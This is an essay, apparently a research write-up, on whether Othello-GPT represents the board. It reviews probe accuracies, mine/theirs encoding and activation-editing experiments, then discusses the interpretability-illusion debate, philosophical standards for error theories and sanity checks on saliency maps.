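The layer numbering in the 2023 table doesn't seem to be the same in every column. In the paper's notation, layer 0 is the initial vector, before any attention. That vector holds only the latest move and its place in the game, which is far too little information for the mine-and-theirs probe to get 90.9% of the board right. The colour probes' scores of 62.2% and 63.4% are much more plausible for that layer. They barely exceed the 61.8% that the researchers got by always choosing the most common state for each square at each point in the game.

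So the mine/yours column probably starts one layer later than the others, after the first full layer, likely because the researchers' software numbers layers from zero. Shifting the column by one row doesn't change the conclusion, since the linear probe on mine and yours still beats both colour probes at every layer.

The baseline from a random network is also hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network, whereas the corresponding probes from 2022 got more than 70% of squares right. A probe that always answered "empty" would score about 46%, so a linear probe on a random network must be able to do better than about 35%. The low baseline makes the trained network look better than it should, so it is safer to leave it out of the argument.

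### Does the code appear in other networks?

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023) trained their own eight-layer network on random games instead of using the released one. Their linear probes scored between 74.9% and 75.8% on colours at every layer. On mine and yours, they scored 90.8% at layer 1, 98.3% at layer 4 and 99.5% from layer 6 on. These figures almost exactly match the mine/yours column above if that column starts at layer 1, and this match is the best evidence for the shifted numbering. The results also show that the player-relative code isn't specific to one set of weights.

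Researchers have since found the same code in networks trained on other games. *MetaOthello* (2026) covers models trained on Othello, on versions with altered rules, on a version with a scrambled vocabulary, and on mixtures of these. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every type of game, though less well in early layers and in the mixed models. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about networks that play Go.

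A player-relative code suits the rules of Othello. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, so swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. With a player-relative code, a single neuron such as number 1393 can detect a legal move on one diagonal for both players. If the network encoded colours instead, it would need two such neurons or some way of combining each colour with the turn.

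The attention heads are also consistent with a mine/theirs representation, and a researcher can inspect them without training a probe. Nanda and colleagues found heads in the first layer that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, nearly all the heads in layers 3 and 4 are of these two types. Early in the project, Nanda had noticed that some heads attended to every other move, but didn't realise until later what this meant.

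If the network stores two independent directions per square, one for empty against filled and one for mine against theirs, the whole board takes up 128 of its 512 dimensions. Nanda calls this a major investment that makes sense only because predicting legal moves is the network's only task. But the directions may not be independent. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes miss some of the structure of the game, in which the square and the owner of the disc on it are distinct concepts.

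### What the first-layer score means

The probe scores 90.9% after one layer, but it would be surprising if the network had worked out almost the whole board by then. Whether a move flips a disc depends on earlier flips, and a single layer has little opportunity to follow such a chain. To interpret the score, we need to know how well a linear probe can predict the same labels from the moves alone.

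Garg's linear baseline reaches 80% on mine and theirs, well below 90.9%. But it uses only the square's own history and its distance from the latest move, and earlier moves elsewhere also carry information. If the opponent played next to one of your discs a few moves ago, that disc is more likely to have flipped, and a linear probe can give weight to that move without computing whether the disc flipped.

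Brodjian and colleagues' experiment is a fairer comparison because their linear probe received the full list of moves. The probe made 79.2% fewer errors than always guessing each square's most common state. That guess should be right at least as often as always answering "empty" (about 46%) and no more often than a guess that also takes the move number into account (61.8%). It is therefore wrong on roughly 38 to 54% of squares, so the probe would be wrong on about 8 to 11%.

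That puts the linear baseline at around 89 to 92% accuracy, a range that includes the first-layer score of 90.9%. The conversion is rough because it combines figures from different experiments, but it suggests that a probe needs little more than a record of who played where to reach the first-layer score. A linear probe could add up those moves into a decent approximation of the board, so at this layer the probe may still be computing much of the board state itself.

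Hazineh and colleagues' smaller networks also suggest that an approximate board is easy to get and already quite useful for predicting moves. They trained versions with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. Probes on the first layer did about equally well in networks with one, four and eight layers. Even the smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the larger ones. However, editing the one-layer network's board did not steer its predictions.

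The later layers are harder to explain away, because the error there falls from 9.1% to 0.4%, and no linear function of the moves comes close to that. Brodjian and colleagues' figures show a similar drop within a single experiment, without any conversion. Their linear probe made about an eighth as many errors with the trained network's activations as with the moves.

Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell which discs the latest move had flipped. Because most squares don't flip on any given move, they reported an F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The score rose from 74.8 at the first layer listed to 97.1 at the sixth. If the network stored only the moves, a probe would have had to compute these flips itself.

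### Which explanations survive

If the probe had been computing the board itself, linear probes would have failed whatever the labels, because they can't work out which discs flip. They succeeded on mine and theirs, so the strongest form of the probe-artefact hypothesis is false. The nonlinear probes of 2022 did compute something, but most likely only the product of ownership and turn.

A weaker possibility is that the network computes many partial results, such as "this line of discs has just flipped D4", and the linear probe adds them up. The network might then have no single record of each square, but it would still have computed the flips. The probe would contribute only a sum, which is also all that a neuron in the next layer has to compute to use the result.

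Nanda takes it as a general principle that if a linear probe can find a feature, the network has already computed it. The first layer shows that this principle needs a baseline, because a linear probe can get most of the board from the moves. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence of computation by the network.

Olah's prediction held up, but Wattenberg's did not, at least for the board as a whole. The network does encode colour nonlinearly, though. The linear probes do not show whether the network uses its board representation, and testing that requires interventions.

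### Linear in terms of what?

Nanda and colleagues say their finding adds to the 2022 paper rather than contradicting it, and they warn against reading too much into the word "linear". Their example, which Wattenberg contributed, is Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two objects depends on the square of their distance. Suppose a network that calculates this force has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance. We could call that a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the law uses. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". Black and white seemed the natural features of an Othello board to the people studying the network, so they missed the simpler, linear representation in terms of mine and theirs.

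If we could define a feature as whatever some neuron outputs, any representation would be linear and the word would mean nothing. The "mine" and "theirs" labels avoid this problem because anyone can work them out from the rules and the moves without looking at the network, and they are the facts that determine whether a move is legal. There was also little room to search for labels that happened to fit, because the new labels only swap black and white on alternate moves, and the probes were tested on games they had not been trained on.

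The choice of labels affects whether we call the representation linear, but not whether the model represents the board. If we know whose turn it is, labelling the pieces mine and theirs gives the same information as labelling them black and white, and a probe with two hidden units per square can convert one labelling into the other.

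## Does the model use the board that the probes read?

Othello-GPT's activations encode the board, but the network might still predict moves without using it. Testing this requires interventions that change the board encoded in the activations. Li and colleagues ran the first ones in 2022, alongside the first probes, using nonlinear probes and colour labels. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with a much simpler edit. Both times, the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with few mistakes.

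Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, list three conditions that mainstream theories set for a pattern of activations to represent a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, influence the model's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. A probe tests only the first condition. An edit to the activations shows that the second is met only if it changes the model's behaviour in the way the hypothesis predicts and the change can't be explained by the disturbance to the network alone.

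### Editing the board by gradient descent

The 2022 edit reverses probe training. It holds the probe's weights fixed and adjusts the model's activations until the probe's output matches a board the researcher has chosen. For example, the chosen board might have a black disc on E6 where the actual board has a white one.

1. Run the network on the game so far, up to a chosen middle layer, and take the vector x for the latest move. Leave the vectors for earlier moves alone.
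2. Feed x to the probe for that layer and compute the loss L, which measures how far the probe's answer is from "black" on E6.
3. Change x slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step. Repeat until the probe classifies E6 as black.
4. Put the edited vector back and let the network compute the next layer.
5. Edit the new vector in the same way, using the next layer's probe, and continue to the last layer. The network then turns the final vector into scores for the 60 possible moves.

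The edit has to be repeated because attention heads keep bringing in information from the earlier moves, whose vectors still fit the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but at the sixth the probe read the old colour again. The change held after they repeated the edit in later layers.

Gradient descent targets only the probe's reading of the board and doesn't use legal moves. So if the model's predictions come to fit the altered board, that fit was not a target of the optimization. However, the researchers did choose a few settings, mainly the starting layer, by how well they worked.

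One vector encodes all 64 squares, so changing one square could disturb others. Li and colleagues tried a penalty for changes to the rest of the board, but it didn't clearly help. Average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 depending on the penalty's weight, compared with 0.22 without it.

### How the score works

After Black opens with C4, Black has discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5, White has one on E5, and White can play C3, C5 or E3. If a researcher then edits the activations so that the probe reads D4 as white, White's legal moves on the altered board are B4, C5, D6, E3 and F4. C3 is no longer legal, because a disc there would have no black disc between it and the white one on D4.

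The altered board has five legal moves, so the researchers would compare them with the network's five highest-scoring moves. The error is the number of moves wrongly included plus the number wrongly omitted. If the top five were B4, C3, C5, D6 and E3, the network would have wrongly included C3 and omitted F4, for an error of 2. If the edit had no effect, C3, C5 and E3 would still come first, followed by two other squares. If neither of those two was legal on the altered board, the error would be 6.

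The two lists are always the same length, so every wrongly included move comes with an omitted one. An average error of 0.12 over 1,000 positions means 120 errors in total, of which 60 are wrong inclusions and 60 are omissions. The network therefore got the complete list of legal moves right in at least 940 positions.

### Boards that no game can reach

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. As a baseline, they compared the network's unedited predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable boards. The latter figure means that at least 970 of the 1,000 predicted move lists were perfect. Two other measures showed a similar trend, including one based on how evenly the network spread its probability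 over the legal moves.

The altered board in the example above is unreachable. Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white, but this board has three black and two white.

Such boards are the harder test of the claim that the probe computed the board from stored moves, because the edit can't succeed by swapping in another game's moves. The network also can't have memorised replies to these positions from training.

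Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines running out from one square, and most of those lines on an unreachable board could also occur in ordinary games. A network that had learned many local rules might therefore predict legal moves well on unreachable boards. It would still be using a representation of the board, because those rules would have to take the states of individual squares as their input.

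The results also meet Millière and Buckner's demand. If the edits merely disturbed the network, it would make scattered mistakes, and we would have no reason to expect the legal moves of one particular altered board. The edits also make the activations misrepresent the board by encoding a different colour for the disc from the one the moves imply, and the network's predictions follow the activations.

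Li and colleagues used the same edit to find which squares matter for a given move. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the version trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move flipped several discs in a line, only the disc next to the new one mattered. This agrees with the rules, because the move flips nothing along the line if that disc already belongs to the player, but if a disc further along belongs to the player, the move still flips the ones before it. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned something about strategy.

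### Adding a direction

Once the linear probes had shown that the network encodes discs as mine and theirs, a researcher could edit the board without gradient descent. Nanda first tried this in March 2023. Let d be the unit vector that points from "theirs" to "mine" for some square. The number x·d then says how far the activations lean towards "mine". Nanda reversed that number and multiplied it by an adjustable strength s:

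x′ = x − (1 + s)(x·d)d.

With s = 1, this is a reflection, and everything at right angles to d stays the same. Nanda made the change after a single layer, the fifth, and it worked well on the first position he tried.

These first tests were case studies, and the edits were imperfect. Nanda varied s from 0 to 16, which affected the results a fair amount. In one position, the edit worked only when he moved it to the fourth layer. Flipping two discs at once had a weaker and less reliable effect. Newly legal moves also tended to score lower than moves that were already legal. Nanda didn't think this was a serious problem, because the network normally gives legal moves a log probability of about −2 and illegal ones about −11. Raising a move from −11 to −4 makes it about a thousand times more likely, even if it still scores lower than the others.

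For the systematic test later that year, Nanda and colleagues used an even simpler formula,

x′ = x + αd,

where d is now the probe's direction for the desired state and α sets the strength. They applied it at every layer. To flip an opponent's disc, they added the "mine" direction, and to erase a disc they added the "empty" direction. They used the scoring method from 2022 on 1,000 test cases, and ran the gradient edit for comparison.

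| Test | Error with no edit | Gradient edit | Linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | |
| 2022, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | |
| 2023, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2023, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 2023, after move 30 | 1.99 | | 0.11 |

The linear edit works at least as well as the gradient edit. It also works in the second half of the game, even though at that stage the network often computes legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board representation is complete.

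The researchers also tested the network's record of which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs reduced the error from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect is weaker than with the board directions, but it suggests that the network uses this record too.

The linear edit is better evidence than the gradient edit because it leaves little room for a search to succeed by luck. Gradient descent can move the activations in any of 512 dimensions and take a different path for every position, so it could easily push the network into a state unlike anything in normal operation. The linear edit uses a fixed direction for each square and state at each layer, and training the probe set those directions before anyone tried an edit. The researcher chooses only the strength of the edit, and that can't encode which moves should become legal on a thousand different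 boards.

Adding the "mine" direction for a disc makes the network predict the moves that become legal when the player owns that disc. There would be no reason to expect this if "mine" and "theirs" were just labels that happened to suit a linear probe. The older result was already strong evidence that the network used what the probe had found, and the newer one shows that the network uses it in the simple form that the linear probe reads.

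### Which layers matter

The linear edit is a single addition, but Nanda and colleagues found that it changed the predictions only when they made it in enough layers. They suggest two reasons. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so later layers may still use information from before the edit. The network might also compensate for the edit, as some language models do when researchers disable one of their parts.

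The starting layer is a compromise. Li and colleagues explain that an edit that starts too early changes layers in which the board representation isn't yet reliable, while one that starts too late leaves the network too little computation to work out the new moves, even though the probe reads the new board. They got their best results by starting at the fourth layer, although they give the fifth in an appendix.

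The failure of late edits is also evidence that the gradient edit does not work by writing the desired moves straight into the output. That was a possibility because the edit continues to the last layer, but editing only the last layers should then have been enough.

Hazineh and colleagues tested the effect of editing a single layer. They took a game position with two possible moves, A and B, ran the network on the game with B played, and edited one layer's activations to match the board after A. They then measured how closely the network's scores resembled those it would have given after A. Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predictions, even though linear probes were close to their most accurate there.

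The layer where a probe reads the board most accurately isn't necessarily the layer where the network uses it. The researchers think the network finishes computing the board in the middle layers and uses that version to predict moves. The accurate board in the last layers may be left over and unused. They also found that a network with four layers and one attention head responded to edits much like the full-sized one, so this use of the board doesn't require all eight layers.

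### Replacing the whole board

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin retrained the network on 5 million random games and tested the linear edits further. After some tuning of the strength, edits to one layer gave nearly perfect results in selected examples rather than across a benchmark. One example flipped two discs at once. Results were nearly ideal even when Baldwin put a disc on an empty square, which directly contradicts the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues had needed to edit several layers, so a strong enough edit to one layer may survive the repair.

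In one of the failures, Baldwin flipped the disc on A1. This shouldn't have affected the legal moves, but the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. The probe showed that the edit had also flipped B2. The directions for neighbouring squares overlap, so moving the activations along one also moves them along the other. The network's predictions were right for the board that the probe read after the edit, though not for the one Baldwin intended. It isn't clear whether the overlap lies in the network's own representation or whether the probe had learned to use B2 as a clue to A1.

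To avoid such spillover, Baldwin replaced the whole board at once, using an approximate inverse of the linear probe's weight matrix. This inverse turns desired scores for the 64 squares into 512 activations. Baldwin used it to build a vector from a position in a different game, then overwrote the network's entire vector at one layer with the result.

Baldwin ran about 28,000 of these replacements and measured how much probability the network gave to moves that were illegal on the new board. The cleanest results came from layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6. When Baldwin replaced the board too early, the network mostly restored the real position, while replacing it too late removed other information that the network needed to compute legal moves.

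This is a severe test, because the new vector contains only what the board probe can express. If the network had relied on anything else in the old vector, overwriting it should have made the predictions incoherent. The network still separated legal from illegal moves fairly well, though not perfectly. Baldwin chose the scores for the desired board by a method he calls rather unrigorous. The later layers could also still use the vectors for earlier moves, but these came from the original game and would have biased the predictions towards the wrong board.

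Baldwin also trained a probe to read whose turn it is, then edited the turn in the early layers. Over the following layers, the network rebuilt its board representation from the other player's point of view. In one example, nearly all the resulting predictions were right, but two illegal moves received as much probability as the legal ones. Those moves were consistent with errors in the rebuilt board. The edit worked poorly in the first few moves of a game but consistently after that.

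Accurate probes don't guarantee successful edits, so the board edits could have failed. Baldwin trained another network on games in which each player favoured one corner, playing the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. Probes identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy, but edits along their directions only partly changed which corner the network's moves favoured, and badly disrupted its board representation. Much of the probes' accuracy probably came from the board position, since a cluster of discs in one corner reveals the player's habit. Probes trained on the ordinary network, which wasn't trained on such games, still reached 93%.

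### When a successful edit misleads

Even an edit that changes the output as intended can give a false picture of how a network works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden activations, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The signal travels only through h₃, because h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

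Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and wants it to behave as if the input were 5. Copying h₃ from a run on 5 does this, as it should. But suppose the researcher instead copies only the part of the activations that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit works even though the direction leaves out h₃. It takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which the output ignores, and uses it to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

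The researchers found something similar in GPT-2. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The researchers searched for directions that would shift the model's preference from one name to the other. One search covered the neurons inside a layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each word's vector separately. Another covered the residual stream. The table gives the reduction in the score gap between the two names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

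| What the researchers copied | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output ignores, and copying all the activations did nothing useful. The layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions don't affect the output, which makes many misleading directions possible. The residual stream is safer because everything the network computes at one position passes through it. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend making edits there and checking by other means how the network uses the direction.

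Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that good explanations also fail the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the edit still works. They apply the test to h₃ in the copying network, which plainly carries the signal. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an edit with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

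The result depends on the length of the vector. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one, as copying along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. The copying network is therefore an example of how an edit can mislead, but we can't use it to judge whether the test works.

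Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that closing almost half the gap is still significant for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not generalise. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where both found a direction that changed the answer in 70% of cases or more.

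The linear edits to Othello-GPT are not very vulnerable to this problem. They change the residual stream along directions that come from probes trained to read the board. In GPT-2, the researchers searched for directions that changed the output, and such a search can pick out an idle pathway because it has the right effect. Training a probe on board labels doesn't reward any effect on the output. The edits could mislead in the same way only if the directions for many squares happened to line up with idle pathways that produced the right legal moves.

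A strong edit can still push activations beyond their normal range and switch on something that is usually idle. Unedited games provide some evidence against this. The neuron that detects a legal move to one square, which Nanda found before training any probe, is active in ordinary play and raises that move's score. Its input weights also line up with the probe's directions for the relevant squares. Makelov and colleagues recommend this kind of additional check.

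The gradient edit is more open to the objection that it switches on an idle pathway, because gradient descent can find unusual combinations of activations. But this edit is also optimised to change the probe's reading, not the moves. An idle pathway would therefore have to be able to work out the legal moves for almost any altered board, and it would be strange for a network to develop that ability and never use it.

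### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

A more general objection applies to nonlinear methods. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if they can match the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable and changing the matching activations have the same effect. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, which makes this standard trivial to meet.

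The assumptions suggest why. One is that different inputs produce different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and compute whatever the algorithm would. Another is that some setting of the activations leads to each possible output. The map can therefore compute what the algorithm's answer should be after a change and select activations that happen to produce it. In that case the map is carrying out the algorithm itself, much as an overly powerful probe can compute the board itself.

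The experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues fitted nonlinear maps to language models with random weights, on the same task of choosing between two names. The edits produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, though the models had learned nothing. The researchers also found successful maps for small trained models that couldn't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough. The problem of maps succeeding on models that can't do the task doesn't arise with linear maps.

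The 2022 edit relied on a nonlinear probe, so its success alone doesn't show that the structure came from the network rather than the probe. But the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues found their maps by training them to make the edits succeed. Li and colleagues trained their probe to classify squares in unedited games. It had one hidden layer and received no information about which edits would produce which moves, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its edits to work on 2,000 altered boards.

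The linear edit avoids this objection because it allows no complicated map. Linearity alone wouldn't be enough, since the misleading directions in GPT-2 were linear too. The Othello result avoids that problem because its directions were determined by board labels rather than by their effect on the moves.

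## What must an error theory show before it dissolves an apparent property?

The edits make it very hard to believe that Othello-GPT's board representation is an artefact of the probes. But in its strongest form, the probe-artefact hypothesis was an error theory as well as a doubt about the evidence, and error theories must meet additional standards. Philosophers worked out most of these standards in arguments about morality and consciousness, where it is much harder to test whether the disputed property exists.

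An error theory has to specify the property it denies and explain how the appearance arises without it. It should also account for all the evidence and make a prediction that the rival account doesn't. Ideally, someone then produces the same appearance in a system that everyone agrees lacks the property. A person who merely suspends judgement has to show much less.

### Mackie's condition

The term "error theory" comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie argued that there are no objective values, meaning that nothing in the world demands or forbids an action regardless of what we want. One argument was that moral codes vary too much. Another was that such values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to perceive them.

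Mackie admitted that denying objective values is so contrary to common sense that it "needs very solid support" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Anti-Realism*). He thought that rejecting them is the less paradoxical option only if we can also explain how the false belief in them became established and why it is "so resistant to criticisms" (quoted in Berker 2019, *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*).

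J. L. Mackie argued that moral values seem objective because of our "tendency to read our feelings into their objects", an idea he took from David Hume. Someone disgusted by an act of cruelty, for example, experiences the wrongness as a feature of the act.

Philosophers give this explanation different roles in Mackie's case against objective values. Harvard's *Mackie’s Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a lecture handout, lists it as a separate argument against moral values. Richard Joyce goes further in *Patterns of Objectification*, where he concludes that Mackie's two famous arguments leave the matter undecided unless someone also explains away the intuitions in favour of morality. He finds Mackie's support for such an explanation weak.

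### The illusion problem

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) considers how we might respond to people who seem to move objects by thought alone. We could accept the power and revise physics to fit it. We could accept it but explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, which would be a reduction. Or we could deny that anyone has the power and look for the trick, which would be a dissolution.

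Frankish takes the last approach to phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of seeing red or being in pain. Illusionists like him hold that experiences only seem to have such qualities. They therefore don't have to solve the "hard problem" of explaining how a physical brain could produce felt qualities, but they do have to explain why experiences seem so vividly to have them. Frankish calls this the illusion problem.

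In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to critics, Frankish (2016) concedes that illusionists can at best offer "vague sketches" of how the illusion arises. He presents illusionism as a research programme, which seems the right description for an error theory that still lacks a mechanism.

### Explaining how

An explanation of a mistaken belief can leave out how the brain produces it, which is the part that matters. *Dissolving the Question* gives the example of someone who argues that free will is an illusion and that hunter-gatherers who believed in it were more optimistic and had more children. Yudkowsky calls this explanation bogus, but even if it were true, it would only explain why evolution favoured the illusion, not how a brain produces it in steps less puzzling than the feeling of being free.

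*Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, discusses Keats's complaint that science had emptied the air of ghosts and the mines of gnomes, and had spoiled the rainbow. *Seq Rerun Explaining vs. Explaining Away* summarises the post as saying that the gnomes have gone but the rainbow is still there. The version on Read the Sequences, a site that collects these posts, adds that people like Keats had their gnomes removed by "flat order of authority", so they were told gnomes weren't real without gaining the understanding that should have come with it.

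Yudkowsky's test for a finished dissolution is that no sense of an unanswered question remains. This test is of little use in a dispute between researchers, who need requirements that others can check. People can feel dissatisfied with a correct explanation for years because it is unfamiliar, and Yudkowsky warns that we may believe we are done when we have only refuted a mistake.

### Five requirements

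An error theory that is meant to replace a claim about a property should do the following:

1. Say exactly which property is absent.
2. Give a mechanism that produces the appearance without that property.
3. Cover all the evidence for the property, not just one strand.
4. Predict something that the rival account does not.
5. Where possible, reproduce the appearance in a system known to lack the property.

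Mackie, Frankish and Yudkowsky all ask for a mechanism. Most of the other requirements exist because a possible mechanism may not be the one at work.

The dispute over what Mackie denied shows the need for exactness most clearly. On the usual reading, he thought that nothing is morally right or wrong. That makes it bizarre that the second half of his book defends a theory of right and wrong. The philosopher Gilbert Harman jokingly compared this to disproving God's existence and then asking whether He was wise and loving. Berker counts 46 places where Mackie denies objective values in his chapter and 14 where he denies objective moral values, but none where he denies moral values as such. On Berker's reading, Mackie thought that moral values exist but depend on our concerns, which would explain the second half of the book.

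If people project their feelings onto actions, that might explain why wrongness seems objective, but it wouldn't follow that nothing is wrong. The debate about consciousness has a similar gap. "Weak" illusionists, in Frankish's terms, hold that felt qualities are real but only seem to be private and indescribable. "Strong" illusionists like Frankish deny that felt qualities exist at all. An explanation of why pain seems private would support the weak view but wouldn't prove the strong one.

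The Harvard handout illustrates the pattern of such arguments with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released. If phlogiston existed, it would be stored in everything flammable and released by burning. Nothing fits that description, so phlogiston doesn't exist. Critics can attack either premise, but the first, which defines the thing in question, is often the weaker. If the definition of a property demands too much, it is easy to show that nothing has it, even though things may still have the property as ordinarily understood.

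An error theory's mechanism must not rely on the property it is meant to explain away. Frankish points out that it would be self-defeating to explain the illusion of felt qualities by saying that our inner observation of experience has felt qualities of its own. The mechanism must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. Another post on Read the Sequences gives the example of a metal plate next to a radiator. "Heat conduction" should mean that the side near the radiator is warmer, but if someone would also say "heat conduction" when that side was cooler, the phrase explains nothing. "Artefact" and "projection" are easy to misuse in the same way.

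The evidence for a property may come in several strands with different causes, so an error theory that explains one strand may not explain the others. For example, a conjuror's method for bending spoons doesn't explain how a compass needle moved. Discrediting one strand weakens the case, but the remaining strands are still evidence for the property.

In the consciousness debate, the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence. Critics say that illusionists explain only our reports and judgements about experience and leave out its felt quality, which we also observe. Frankish replies that observations, including those of our own minds, are open to revision. This disagreement is much less serious for a neural network, because the evidence is measurements that both sides can repeat.

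If an error theory and its rival predict the same observations, only considerations such as simplicity can decide between them. The philosopher R. M. Hare put this challenge to Mackie by imagining two worlds, one with objective values and one without, in which people care about exactly the same things, and asking how the worlds differ. In a passage reposted as *Extract 8* (2017), Mackie answers that they differ in how people come to care about something new. If there were objective values, people could acquire a concern just by finding something out, whereas without them new feelings would have to develop. This would be hard to test, but it is the right kind of answer because it identifies something the two theories predict differently.

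Reproducing an appearance is the best way to show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce it. Frankish describes a wooden-looking object made by the psychologist Richard Gregory. It has an ungainly shape, but from exactly one angle it looks like a Penrose triangle, a solid figure that can't exist in three dimensions. Anyone who walks round it can see how the illusion works.

Machine-learning researchers can copy a network, scramble its weights and run the analysis again. Consciousness researchers have no such control. They can imagine philosophical zombies, which function just as we do and report the same experiences but have no phenomenal consciousness. But they can't experiment on an imagined being, and whether it would really differ from us is part of the dispute.

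Even a perfect reproduction doesn't establish that the same mechanism produced the original case. For example, the fact that mirages can look like lakes doesn't show that every apparent lake is a mirage.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture meant to show which parts of an image affected a classifier's output. The simplest kind computes the gradient ∂S/∂x for each pixel x, where S is the network's score for a label such as "bird". The gradient measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the score, and brighter spots mark larger gradients. More elaborate methods produce cleaner pictures, often with a crisp outline of the bird, which can give the impression that the network has learned to rely on the bird.

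Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers, including a large one for photographs, with random ones, working back from the output layer towards the input. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise their training images but could not learn what distinguishes one category from another.

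The maps from plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights. Guided Backpropagation gives some of the crispest pictures, but its maps changed very little when the researchers randomised the higher layers. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

To dissolve an apparent property, an error theory must identify the mechanism that produces the appearance as well as reproduce it. Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients backwards through the network as usual, but discards negative values at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel showed mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that this procedure approximately recovers parts of the input image, largely regardless of the network's decision.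 This is why the method's map of a bird photograph shows the bird's outline.

The experiment undermines only the claim that these particular maps show what the trained network relies on. The network may still rely on the bird, and a better method might detect that.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to an early version of the experiment in defense of integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They argued that the comparison had ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, and had included pixels that score zero by construction. When they corrected both choices, they found no correlation between the maps of the trained and random networks.

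Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of tasks confounded the results. Two networks might produce similar maps because the task leaves few sensible alternatives. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for instance, there is little to highlight except the digit.

Binder and colleagues (2023) found two problems with the test. When researchers randomise only the upper layers, features that were strongly active below them still tend to contribute strongly to the output, so even a good map should stay partly the same. Uninformative maps, with no relation between neighbouring pixels, can also easily score well. So neither passing the test nor partial similarity proves whether a method works. The case against Guided Backpropagation is stronger than a general case against saliency maps would be, because a mechanism supports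 it.

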